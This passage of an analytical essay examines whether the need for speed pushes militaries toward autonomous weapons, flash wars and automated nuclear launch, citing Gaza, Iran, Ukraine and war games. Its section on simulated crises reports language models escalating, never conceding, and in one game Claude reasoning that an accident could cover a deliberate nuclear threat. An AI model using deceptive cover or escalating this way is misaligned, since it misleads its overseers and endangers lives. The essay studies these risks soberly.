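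Whether that is true depends partly on the laser. Suppose 100 drones come into range at 2 km and fly in at 25 m/s, which gives the base 80 seconds. If the laser needs five seconds to burn through each drone, it can destroy 16. An operator who takes three seconds to approve each target could approve 26 in that time, working on the next target while the laser fires at the previous one, so approval would add almost no delay. Ten lasers could destroy all 100 drones, but only if the base stopped requiring separate approval for each one.

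An officer could instead give one order to fire at everything approaching the base. This is reasonable if no friendly aircraft are nearby, but dangerous otherwise. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft. Directive 3000.09's exemption for supervised defences could cover such a laser.

Scharre said that militaries had air and missile defences with automatic modes but had not widely used those modes in conflict.

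### Israeli target lists

In Gaza, machines were used much earlier in the attack. Lavender, the system described by the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target, marked people as suspected militants, and another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to strike. Neither system fired weapons, and officers still approved the strikes.

The dispute is about how much that approval involved. According to The Cipher Brief, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that junior operators were under extreme pressure to strike quickly and relied on lists they could not properly check. The Israeli military rejected this account when it appeared in 2024. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied using AI to identify militants, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

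The officers spoke anonymously, and the military had its reputation and possible legal cases to consider. Their accounts also conflict less than they appear to. An army can require independent examination and still set a pace at which officers skip it. A database that ranks people by how closely they resemble militants can be used as a target list, whatever the army calls it.

If the reporting is right, the human check shrank to 20 seconds per name because commanders wanted more targets than their staff could examine. Reaction time doesn't explain it, because most of the people on the list could not have been about to move or attack at any given moment, though a few may have been. Checking 1,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about five and a half hours. At ten minutes each, it would take 167 hours, which 21 officers could manage in a single eight-hour shift.

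### American targeting in 2025 and 2026

The United States has since used AI to prepare attacks on a larger scale. Its main system, Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance video and other intelligence. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons in the air campaign that began on 28 February 2026.

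Maven also included Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model. The Decoder, summarising reports in the Washington Post and the Guardian, called this the first large-scale use of advanced generative AI in combat. The system reportedly suggested hundreds of targets with their coordinates, ranked them, recommended weapons based on available stocks and past performance, and used automated reasoning to assess whether a strike would be legal. Targeting staff therefore received proposals for much of what they used to work out themselves.

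Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He also promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. In April he repeated that humans were always in the loop, The Morung Express reported in *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. These are a commander's wartime assurances, and they do not show how long anyone spent on a target or how often they rejected one. But no official or major news report has described an American strike that nobody approved.

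A moderator at the Council on Foreign Relations said the United States was also using some of its new autonomous weapons in the war. She did not name them, and she too cited Cooper's statement that people made the final decisions. Her remark is too vague to be evidence that a weapon chose its own targets.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before it. This is hard to reconcile with Cooper's comparison in Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). He called the assault nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, which American forces carried out without Maven. The two figures may measure different things, such as the output of a given staff and the size of the whole attack, but the tenfold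 increase can't simply refer to how many targets the United States could hit.

A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but the decision on each could have taken longer, because many officers can work at once and an attacker that picks the date of a war can prepare much of its first day's list in advance. Reviewing each target for thirty minutes would take 500 hours, and the United States could supply the 63 people needed to do that in one eight-hour shift.

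The stronger reason for using AI here is the amount of data. Dougherty (2026), in *Beast in the Machine*, cites a 2019 estimate by the US director of national intelligence that, if trends continued, American agencies would need more than eight million imagery analysts, over five times the number of people in the government with top-secret clearances. No military could hire that many, so software has to choose which images people see, and the person who approves the resulting targets has no say over the images it leaves out.

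On the first day of the campaign, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials told the New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding does not establish whether Maven proposed the target, whether the intelligence was wrong, or how carefully anyone checked it.

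The United States is pushing for further delegation. In an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered work on AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it.) He also set up a board that can waive requirements not written into law. In principle, the board could waive requirements in Directive 3000.09, which is department policy rather than law, although the strategy does not mention the directive.

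Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote mostly about how quickly the department adopts new software, although the heading sounds like the third premise. He wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release and wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". A military could follow this instruction fully and still have a person approve every shot.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic argued about speed

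In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic would not permit its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose. Michael defended the Pentagon's position on autonomous weapons by citing cases in which a person would be too slow.

The main example given by the Pentagon's chief technology officer was Golden Dome, a planned missile-defence system with weapons in space. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he described a scenario with 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He argued that a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, and that an automatic response would carry little risk because it would happen in space. He told Pirate Wires that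 stationing people in orbit to do the job would be impractical.

An operator on the ground could approve the shot if the link held, since a radio signal takes about three milliseconds to reach a satellite 1,000 km away. Ninety seconds is also longer than the minute or so that the Patriot crew had before it shot down the Tornado. Michael's point about discrimination is stronger. If the missile releases decoys, an operator may learn nothing useful from looking at them, however long he has, and his approval would just repeat the computer's answer.

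These examples are all defensive, and by Michael's account Anthropic offered exceptions for both the missile and the drone swarm. He rejected case-by-case exceptions because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. Anthropic called his description of these exchanges "patently false", according to a Semafor report cited by Pirate Wires. If he is right about the offers, the two sides largely agreed on engagements that are too fast for people, but disagreed about who should decide on cases nobody had foreseen.

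Amodei did not dispute that speed could matter. In his statement of 26 February, he wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them and proper oversight did not exist. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said he was worried that "we may need to keep up" with adversaries who built such weapons. Michael made the same argument to CBS News, saying the military had to prepare for what China was doing.

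Both men therefore accepted a version of the fourth premise, that a rival's autonomous weapons could become a reason to build one's own. Neither pointed to a Chinese weapon that already made this necessary. Michael said that fully autonomous systems would "someday" be real and that early versions were appearing. Amodei said that, as far as Anthropic knew, nobody in the military had yet run into its restrictions. Courts have since divided over the government's retaliation, ruling for Anthropic in August (MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*) and for the Pentagon in September (PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026)), but neither case depended on how fast a weapon must fire.

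### Whether people have left the loop, and why

The table lists what the machine does in each case, what a person still decides and the most likely reason for the arrangement.

| Case | Machine's part | Person's part | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya | May have found and attacked targets alone (unconfirmed) | At least the launch | Unclear, but not reaction time |
| Drones that finish an attack, Ukraine | Follows and hits the target | Chooses the target, but cannot stop the attack once the link fails | Jamming |
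| V2U and Saker Scout | Searches for and selects targets (claimed) | At least the launch | Probably jamming |
| Interceptor drones | In some models, steers the final approach | Chooses which aircraft to attack | Reaction time for the steering, lack of pilots for the rest |
| Automatic guns and lasers against drones | Can select targets and fire | Switches the system on and can override it | Reaction time and number of drones |
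| Lavender and the Gospel, Gaza | Proposes people and buildings | Approves strikes, reportedly in about 20 seconds (the army disputes this) | Number of targets and lack of staff |
| Maven with Claude, Iran | Ranks targets and recommends weapons | Makes the final decision, according to the US military | Volume of data and lack of analysts |

Outside narrow defence, militaries have seldom removed the person from the choice of target. The Harpy selects radars to attack without a person choosing them. The V2U, the Saker Scout and the Kargu-2 may have selected vehicles or people in the same way, but the evidence for this is thin. Much more often, a person chooses the target but cannot then call off the attack, or approves a target that software has proposed. Requiring approval formally keeps a human in the loop, but in Gaza it may have been little more than a formality.

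This record could understate how far delegation has gone. As Kallenborn pointed out, a Kargu-2 working by itself looks exactly like one flown by a pilot, and an army that let its drones choose their own targets would have good reasons to keep quiet. But a few such weapons would be easier to hide than a general change in how armies fight, and drone pilots would not be so valuable in Ukraine if machines had replaced them.

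Speed was rarely the reason militaries delegated decisions to machines. It does explain why they delegated automatic defences and the last second of an interception, which supports the first premise. The second premise was partly right, because machines did take over more of the attack, but in Ukraine the reason was jamming, which an operator cannot overcome by reacting faster. In Gaza and Iran, speed meant how many targets a staff could process in a day. More people or fewer strikes would have relieved that pressure, although no realistic number of analysts could look at every image Maven receives.

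Rivalry has also contributed to delegation, though not in the way the fourth premise describes. Russia and Ukraine each jammed the other's drones to protect their own troops, which gave both a reason to build drones that could operate without a pilot. That reason did not depend on either side suspecting the other of delegating. Even a fully trusted promise to keep humans in the loop would not have removed it, because the jamming would have continued.

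## Flash war: escalation faster than people can intervene

The fifth premise is that once both sides let their forces act without human approval, those forces can escalate a conflict by reacting to one another. The wars of the 2020s have not tested this, because people still chose or approved most of the targets. The argument that a flash war could happen therefore rests on an analogy with financial markets, a scenario by two arms-control scholars, and a few war games and simulations.

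### Scharre and the stock-market crash of 2010

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) asked how much damage an autonomous system could do before a person corrected it. The answer depends on how harmful each mistake is and how long the correction takes. If a faulty weapon attacks a wrong target every five seconds and its supervisor needs a minute to notice and stop it, it attacks 12 wrong targets. If 100 weapons run the same faulty software, they attack 1,200. A weapon that needs approval for each attack can do much less harm, because the operator can refuse the next attack after seeing one go wrong.

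Everyone who works at a nuclear power station wants it to run safely, but a weapon also has an enemy who wants it to fail. The enemy may hack it, feed it false data, or learn how it behaves and exploit the pattern, which Scharre called behavioural hacking. Militaries keep their software secret partly to prevent this, so neither side can predict how their software will interact.

Scharre's example of such a reaction was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. American regulators first concluded that an automated program had sold in 20 minutes what would normally take several hours to sell, and that high-speed trading programs had then driven prices down further. Others disputed this account, and in 2015 prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. The analogy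 depends only on the finding that fast programs made the fall worse, which is less disputed.

Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too quickly. On one day in August 2015, the exchanges' breakers tripped more than 1,000 times. Scharre stressed that war has no equivalent because there is no arbiter to call a time-out. Altmann and Sauer similarly argued in 2017 that a stock exchange has an authority that can enforce rules on every trader, while states have no such authority above them. Financial losses are also easier to reverse than military losses such as the sinking of a ship. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades.

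Scharre was using the term itself by 2018, when he wrote in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), "Flash crashes are bad enough; a flash war would be downright disastrous." He also gave the title "Flash War" to a part of his book *Army of None*, published the same year. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, used the term more loosely when they imagined a flash war between the United States and China in May 2024. In their story neither side deploys fully autonomous weapons, and leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange without being sure what caused the war. The danger there is that people approve an escalation they don't understand, rather than that automated forces fight before anyone can stop them.

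### Two swarms in a crisis

Altmann and Sauer gave the most detailed account of how automated forces might do this. They wrote about swarms of drones, which militaries were already testing. In October 2016 the Pentagon had demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones called Perdix. The scenario runs as follows:

1. In a severe political crisis, two rivals believe that war could break out, and they deploy their swarms close together.
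2. One swarm's sensors pick up a false sign of attack. The software may take a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, misread a sudden move by the other swarm, or simply malfunction.
3. A real attack could destroy the swarm within seconds, so the software cannot wait for more information. It may take evasive action, or it may fire back before it loses its weapons.
4. The other swarm now detects a real attack and fires too.
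5. Each side's software continues to respond to the other's. The fighting turns a crisis into a war, or makes an existing war more violent, before anyone realises that the first alarm was false.

The third step is an example of crisis instability, in which each side has a reason to strike before it has checked its information. The time available to the software depends on the weapons. A missile at 900 m/s crosses 3 km in just over three seconds. A small drone that attacks by flying into its target at 30 m/s takes 100 seconds to cover the same distance, which might give a supervisor time to recognise a glint of sunlight. The scenario is therefore more plausible for large combat drones armed with missiles than for swarms of very small drones, whose payloads Altmann and Sauer put at a few hundred grams at most.

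Even a rare false alarm becomes likely if enough swarms spend enough time near the enemy. Suppose a swarm's software wrongly detects an attack once every 10,000 hours on average, and 50 swarms spend a 30-day crisis within range of their rivals. Together they operate for 36,000 hours, which would produce an average of 3.6 false alarms. The chance of having no false alarms that month is e^(−3.6), or less than 3%.

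CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* offers a reason to doubt that software would be so quick to see an attack. Wars are rare, so a program trained on past data should usually interpret an unusual event as something more ordinary. This argument is good for software that assesses a rival's intentions over several days, but less convincing for a swarm, because the swarm's designers decide how sure the software must be before it fires.

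Suppose failing to answer a real attack costs *L* and answering a false one costs *C*. If *p* is the chance that the attack is real, firing has the lower expected cost when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If the designers think a mistaken counter-attack could start a war, and rate this as 99 times worse than losing the swarm, the software should fire only when the probability that the swarm is under attack is at least 99%. If they consider only the wasted missiles, and value them at a tenth of the swarm, the threshold falls to about 9%. A navy that tests its swarms mainly on whether they survive may end up close to the lower threshold without anyone having chosen it.

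Altmann and Sauer also argued that swarms make a deliberate surprise attack more tempting. The attacker risks none of its own soldiers, and the drones can be cheap and are hard to stop when they come from many directions at once. Such an attack would not itself be a flash war, because a person would still order it, but a military that fears a surprise attack has more reason to believe a false alarm.

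### How an exchange grows or dies out

A military can test how often its own swarm raises false alarms and how strongly the swarm responds to them, so Altmann and Sauer's claim that nobody could test or train for these interactions beforehand is partly too strong. But it cannot test the two swarms together, and whether the fighting escalates depends on both.

Their example from the book trade is a simple way to see this. In April 2011, two sellers on Amazon used programs that set prices by reacting to each other, and an out-of-print biology textbook rose to $23.7 million before one of the sellers intervened. Suppose one program always charged 25% more than its rival, and the other always charged 1% less. These percentages are invented. Each rule is harmless by itself, but every full round multiplies the price by

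1.25 × 0.99 = 1.2375.

A book that starts at $50 passes $23.7 million after 62 rounds.

Two swarms could behave similarly. If each takes one second to respond to every missile it detects with two of its own, one missile fired at a glint of sunlight leads to volleys of 2, 4, 8 and so on. After ten seconds the volley reaches 1,024 missiles, if the swarms have that many left. But if one side fires only one missile for every four it detects, each full round, with one response from each side, multiplies the volleys by 2 × ¼ = ½, and the shooting dies out.

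One side can therefore stop the escalation alone by responding weakly enough. But it has to know roughly how strongly its rival will respond, which the rival keeps secret, and it has to accept firing less than its rival in the meantime. If the first attack was real, the side that holds back may lose its swarm.

### What the scenario requires

Altmann and Sauer accept that a swarm would not set off this kind of escalation against an enemy without autonomous weapons. The swarm could still fire at a false alarm and kill people, but people on the other side would decide what happened next. The scenario also requires that the two forces are in contact, that their software is authorized to return fire, and that nothing makes it pause first. If any of these conditions is missing, the exchange may stop, and a military can remove some of them without its rival's consent.

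Distance is the simplest factor to change. A missile flying at 900 m/s needs a minute to cover 54 km, so swarms that stay that far apart leave a supervisor some time to check an alarm. Geography doesn't always allow that much separation. The demilitarised zone between North and South Korea is about 4 km wide, and the same missile would cross it in less than five seconds. It would take nearly two and a half minutes to cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 km wide at its narrowest.

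Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement among the leading powers to limit or rule out encounters between autonomous swarms, but thought none of them would accept it because they would have to give up too much military capability. A rule about distance would require them to give up less, and would be easier to verify than a rule about software because a rival can often see where a swarm is. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea is a precedent. It was meant to stop their ships and aircraft from manoeuvring dangerously near each other.

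Commanders can also restrict what the software may shoot at. If a swarm can intercept incoming missiles by itself but needs human approval to attack whatever launched them, a false alarm wastes ammunition and probably kills nobody. The other side might mistake the interceptors for an attack, but it would have less reason to if it had the same restriction. The main danger comes from systems that automatically attack the source of incoming fire.

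A built-in pause would work like a stock exchange's circuit breaker, but the side that pauses can lose forces while it waits. A swarm of 100 drones that loses ten every second under attack would lose half its strength in a five-second pause. If the same swarm were 54 km from the enemy, the first missile would take 30 seconds to arrive, so the swarm could pause for that long without losses. Pauses are therefore practical at long range but would cause heavy losses at short range, where militaries would need them most.

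### Weapon speed and decision speed

A broader objection is that decision time rarely determines how fast a war moves, because missiles, ships and aircraft still have to cross the distance between the sides. Suppose two navies 500 km apart fire cruise missiles at each other, and the missiles fly at 250 m/s. Each missile takes about 33 minutes to arrive. If a person needs five minutes to order the reply, each exchange takes about 38 minutes, and a machine that replies at once shortens it by only 13%.

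Forces also run out of ammunition. A swarm that has fired all its missiles can do little more, and a warship usually has to return to port to reload its larger missiles. On this view, automated forces could fight a battle very quickly, but the need to rearm would slow the war as a whole.

The calculation assumes that each side waits to be hit before it replies. If one side's sensors detect the other's launch, its software can order a counter-attack within seconds, and the other side can respond just as quickly. Both fleets might fire all their missiles in the first minute or two, although nothing would explode for another half an hour. The flight time would then help only if people could still divert or destroy their own missiles. During the Cold War, flight times of at least ten minutes gave people a chance to find out that a warning was false before they launched anything in return.

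Cyberattacks have no flight time comparable to a missile's, so defenders must automate their response, according to a 2020 analysis from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute. But blocking an intrusion doesn't harm the attacker. Serious retaliation usually requires access to the enemy's networks, which may take people months to obtain, so an automatic response could use only what they had already prepared.

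A clash that ended within minutes could also lead to a longer war. Leaders who learned that several hundred sailors had just died would have to decide whether to retaliate, probably before they knew which side's software had fired first. On 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats that almost certainly never happened. People made all the decisions that followed and had hours or days to make them, yet American aircraft bombed North Vietnam the next day, and by 7 August Congress had authorised the president to use force.

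But leaders don't always escalate. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. Iraq said it was a mistake, and the United States did not retaliate. An automated clash could make such restraint harder, because more people might die before anyone stopped it. It could also make restraint easier, because both governments could blame the software and neither would have to admit backing down. The weapon-speed objection makes it less likely that machines would fight an entire war before anyone could intervene, but they could still start one.

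### RAND's war game

Most experiments on machines and escalation concern this larger kind of conflict. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes a wargame set in a future East Asia. China faced the United States and its allies, including Japan, all with large numbers of autonomous systems. The players chose how much autonomy to give these systems and used the settings to signal resolve. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation".

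The order of events, as the Sasakawa Peace Foundation retold it, makes the role of speed hard to identify:

- The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI system, with little effect.
- During an exercise near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, the Americans and Japanese made their ships' missile defences fully autonomous. China only watched.
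- On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
- China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.
- Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew after suffering damage and casualties.

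The foundation says the conflict escalated because each side struggled to understand what the machines were doing and the players found it easy to attack craft with nobody on board. Either could happen in a slow conflict. The decision to sink the submarine, which made a contest between machines deadly, came after the Americans and Japanese had judged China's behaviour unacceptable.

RAND's game can't separate the effect of speed from the effects of puzzling machine decisions and uncrewed targets, because the players chose their own autonomy settings and RAND did not set up a matching game with slower machines. Speed may still have mattered in ways this account leaves out. RAND called the work exploratory.

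The game also suggested that restraint by one side may not be enough to prevent escalation. Japan and the United States left more decisions to people and put more machines at the front, a combination RAND considered less escalatory. China did the reverse, and it controlled when the conflict escalated.

### Language models in simulated crises

Later experiments replaced the human players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, all now long out of date: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In each simulation, a single model controlled eight fictional countries.

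Each simulation lasted 14 turns, each representing one day. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for using nuclear weapons. They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios. The neutral scenario began without any prior attack.

None of the models significantly de-escalated over the 14 days, and in some runs the escalation score jumped by more than 50% in a single turn. GPT-3.5 escalated the most. Its average score in the neutral scenario rose from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156% (the paper gives 256%, which is the final score as a percentage of the first). GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, but nuclear attacks made up about 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions.

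The prompts probably affected these results, as Rivera and colleagues acknowledged, and most of the increases from the first day to the last were not statistically significant. The simulations also tested the models' judgement, not their speed. Every action took effect immediately and every turn lasted a day, so a slow human government could have acted just as often.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly influenced by how a scenario was framed.

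Payne, of King's College London, then ran his own simulation with three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played in pairs, as the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced their intentions and then chose an action. They chose simultaneously, and their actions did not have to match their announcements.

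Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini reached all-out nuclear war only once and GPT-5.2 twice. Eight of the available actions were concessions, from minimal ones to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 seemed to escalate much further when games had a deadline. Nine games had no explicit deadline, and 12 ended by a fixed turn. On Payne's scale, where 450 marks the first use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, and won six of its eight games with one.

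The deadlines set the turn on which a game would end, not how quickly a model had to respond, so these results don't show that pressure to decide quickly causes escalation. A player about to lose on the last turn has a reason to gamble, however long it has to think. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and Payne accepts that he could not fully separate the effect of timing from that of the scenarios.

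The simulation is also relevant to the false alarm in Altmann and Sauer's scenario. Payne's program occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised attack. Only that player was told it was an accident, so the opponent could not distinguish it from a deliberate move. At least one such accident occurred in 86% of the games. In one game, Claude reasoned that its own accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat it was about to make.

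Accidents may also explain some of the most extreme results. Payne's main text attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars to accidents, which pushed already severe choices to the top of the scale, but some of his footnotes describe the same attacks as GPT-5.2's own choice. If the main text is right, only Gemini deliberately started an all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

### What an experiment on speed would need

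CSIS has criticised the literature on flash war for relying on reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games without testing its claims. In early 2023, its own experiment randomly assigned 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience to two groups. Both handled the same crisis between fictional nuclear powers, but only one group knew how extensively the rival used AI. The groups' first responses did not differ significantly. Most players in both groups combined diplomatic, economic and other measures with military ones.

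CSIS took this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The evidence is weak because the groups differed in what they knew about the rival's AI, not in whether machines made decisions or how fast they acted. The rival's moves also followed a script, so the two sides could not keep escalating in response to each other. With only 29 players, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups. Its best evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory may be that players looked for ways to slow the crisis down and talk to the other side.

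In September 2026, an article in War on the Rocks called for war games with AI players to be run more like scientific experiments, with controlled variables and enough runs to measure whether a result is significant. For flash war, this would mean giving both sides the same weapons and software in every game, planting a false alarm, and varying only how long their forces wait before returning fire. If a one-second wait led to war much more often than a five-minute wait, speed would be the likely cause. Repeating the games with the forces farther apart would then show how much distance could reduce the danger.

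## Whether the pressure reaches nuclear decisions

A clash between automated conventional forces would be most dangerous if it led to nuclear war. The language models in Payne's simulations used nuclear weapons readily, but there is no public evidence that any government has let an AI system decide whether to launch real ones. Whether the pressure for speed could change that depends partly on how much time leaders have to decide.

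### The time available

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) write in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that a land-based missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States and a submarine-launched missile about 15. A submarine close to the coast could cut that to about ten minutes.

Leaders get only part of this time. Satellites have to detect the heat of the launch, radars have to confirm it, and officers have to brief the president. If he decides to retaliate, his order has to reach the crews, and their missiles have to leave their silos before the enemy's warheads arrive. Suppose the steps before his decision take ten minutes and the steps after it take another ten. He then has ten minutes to decide if the enemy's missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and none if it takes 15. Published estimates of his decision time are similar. Lowther and McGiffin gave the president six minutes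 at most, and the Congressional Research Service gave him less than ten.

That is far longer than the 11 seconds a ship's crew has to respond to a fast missile. Nuclear retaliation also differs from missile defence because it doesn't stop the weapons already in flight. A president who waits may lose the missiles in silos, and perhaps his own life, but submarines at sea can still retaliate days later. The deadline therefore applies only to the weapons and leaders that the first strike would destroy.

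### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for rocket flames. Petrov later explained that he would not have expected the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

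*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) argues that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. "Easily" may be too strong, because Petrov could not launch anything himself and the ground radars had detected nothing. But his superiors would have had only minutes to judge his report of an attack, in one of the tensest years of the Cold War.

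A calculation with invented numbers shows why doubt was reasonable. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given night is one in 100,000. The satellites detect 99% of real attacks and raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000. When they raise an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is

0.0000099 / (0.0000099 + 0.001) ≈ 1%.

If radars with the same error rates also report missiles, and their errors are independent of the satellites' errors, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 91%. But in a crisis so severe that the chance of an attack that night is one in 100 before any alarm, the satellites' alarm alone raises it to about 91%. Officers therefore have the most reason to believe a false alarm during a severe crisis, which is also when acting on it would be easiest.

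### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also prepared for an attack that killed its leaders. Its Perimeter system, from the 1980s, could pass on an order to retaliate without them. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. According to Horowitz, most accounts describe these steps:

1. Perimeter detects a nuclear attack and notifies the General Staff.
2. If nobody responds, it transfers the authority to launch to local commanders.
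3. It fires communications rockets, which transmit the launch order to the forces.

Lowther and McGiffin add that Soviet leaders had to activate the system first and intended to do so only in exceptional circumstances. It is unclear how much choice the people at the end of the chain had. In Horowitz's summary, commanders receive the authority to launch, while in Lowther and McGiffin's later account, the rockets transmit authorisation codes and the forces then launch. Lowther and McGiffin also cite Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces in the 1990s, as saying that the system still works and has improved. He may be right, but as a retired Russian general he has good reason to want Americans to believe this.

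Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who doubted a warning could activate the system and wait, confident that Soviet forces would retaliate if the warning proved true. If that was its purpose, the Soviets automated part of the launch process in case an attack killed their leaders, not because their leaders decided too slowly.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued that the United States might also need an automated system, because new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving presidents too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and order it. Stealthy cruise missiles could arrive undetected, and a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. In their view, deterrence would fail if an enemy came to believe it could prevent American retaliation.

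They considered three other remedies. The United States could move its land-based missiles around by road and rail so more would survive. It could strike first if intelligence showed an attack was coming. Or it could station missiles near its rivals, giving them equally little warning, in the hope of persuading them to negotiate. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, select a response the president had approved in advance, and order it. They did not insist on this option, and said their main concern was that existing plans ignored the shrinking time to respond. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, reported the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. That is accurate about the moment of launch but omits the president's advance choices.

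Five years later, in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, they described two modes for the software. In manual mode, it would process warnings faster and remind the president which response he had preferred for that kind of attack. In automatic mode, it would order the response itself. A president could switch to automatic during a crisis and warn the enemy that he had done so. To prevent errors, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

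They compared this safeguard with the present practice of confirming a launch by both satellite and radar. But satellites and radars measure different things, whereas several programs reading the same infrared image could all mistake the same patch of sunlight for a rocket. The pair also argued that the warning system has already collected plenty of training data. It has plenty from missile tests and space launches, so software could probably learn to recognise a launch. But there is no comparable record of nuclear attacks, and Horowitz points out that developers would have to train the software on simulated ones.

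O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed the claim that leaders had less time to decide than before. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is slower over long distances than an ordinary missile and so gives more warning, though its target is harder to predict. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, cannot reach the military headquarters in Nebraska. Submarines could surprise Washington with cruise missiles, but they had been able to for decades. The argument is good for Avangard and Poseidon but weaker for cruise missiles, because an old vulnerability may still need a remedy.

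O'Brien preferred remedies that keep people in charge, such as mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight. He also suggested giving submarine crews a letter of last resort, like those in which British prime ministers tell their submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A letter serves much of the same purpose as a dead hand, but it leaves a person with time to find out what has happened.

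O'Brien also objected that the data would be unreliable. Before a war, an enemy would feed false information to American sensors. Once fighting began, it would attack the sensors and the links between them. The software would then have to determine whether a satellite had gone silent because of a nuclear attack, a conventional attack or a fault. He doubted that even people would do this well, but thought a computer could do far worse.

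Automatic mode must also prevent more wars than it starts. Suppose American submarines already deter so well that the chance of a nuclear attack in a given crisis is only one in 1,000. Even if automatic mode deterred perfectly, it could remove only that risk. If its chance of launching by mistake were higher than one in 1,000, it would make nuclear war more likely.

### How fast conventional war could affect nuclear forces

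Fast conventional fighting could also put pressure on nuclear decisions even if no one automates the launch. Horowitz argues that leaders may fear losing a war, or being killed, before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt *launch on warning*, which means firing when sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. Or they might choose *pre-delegation*, which means authorising subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances.

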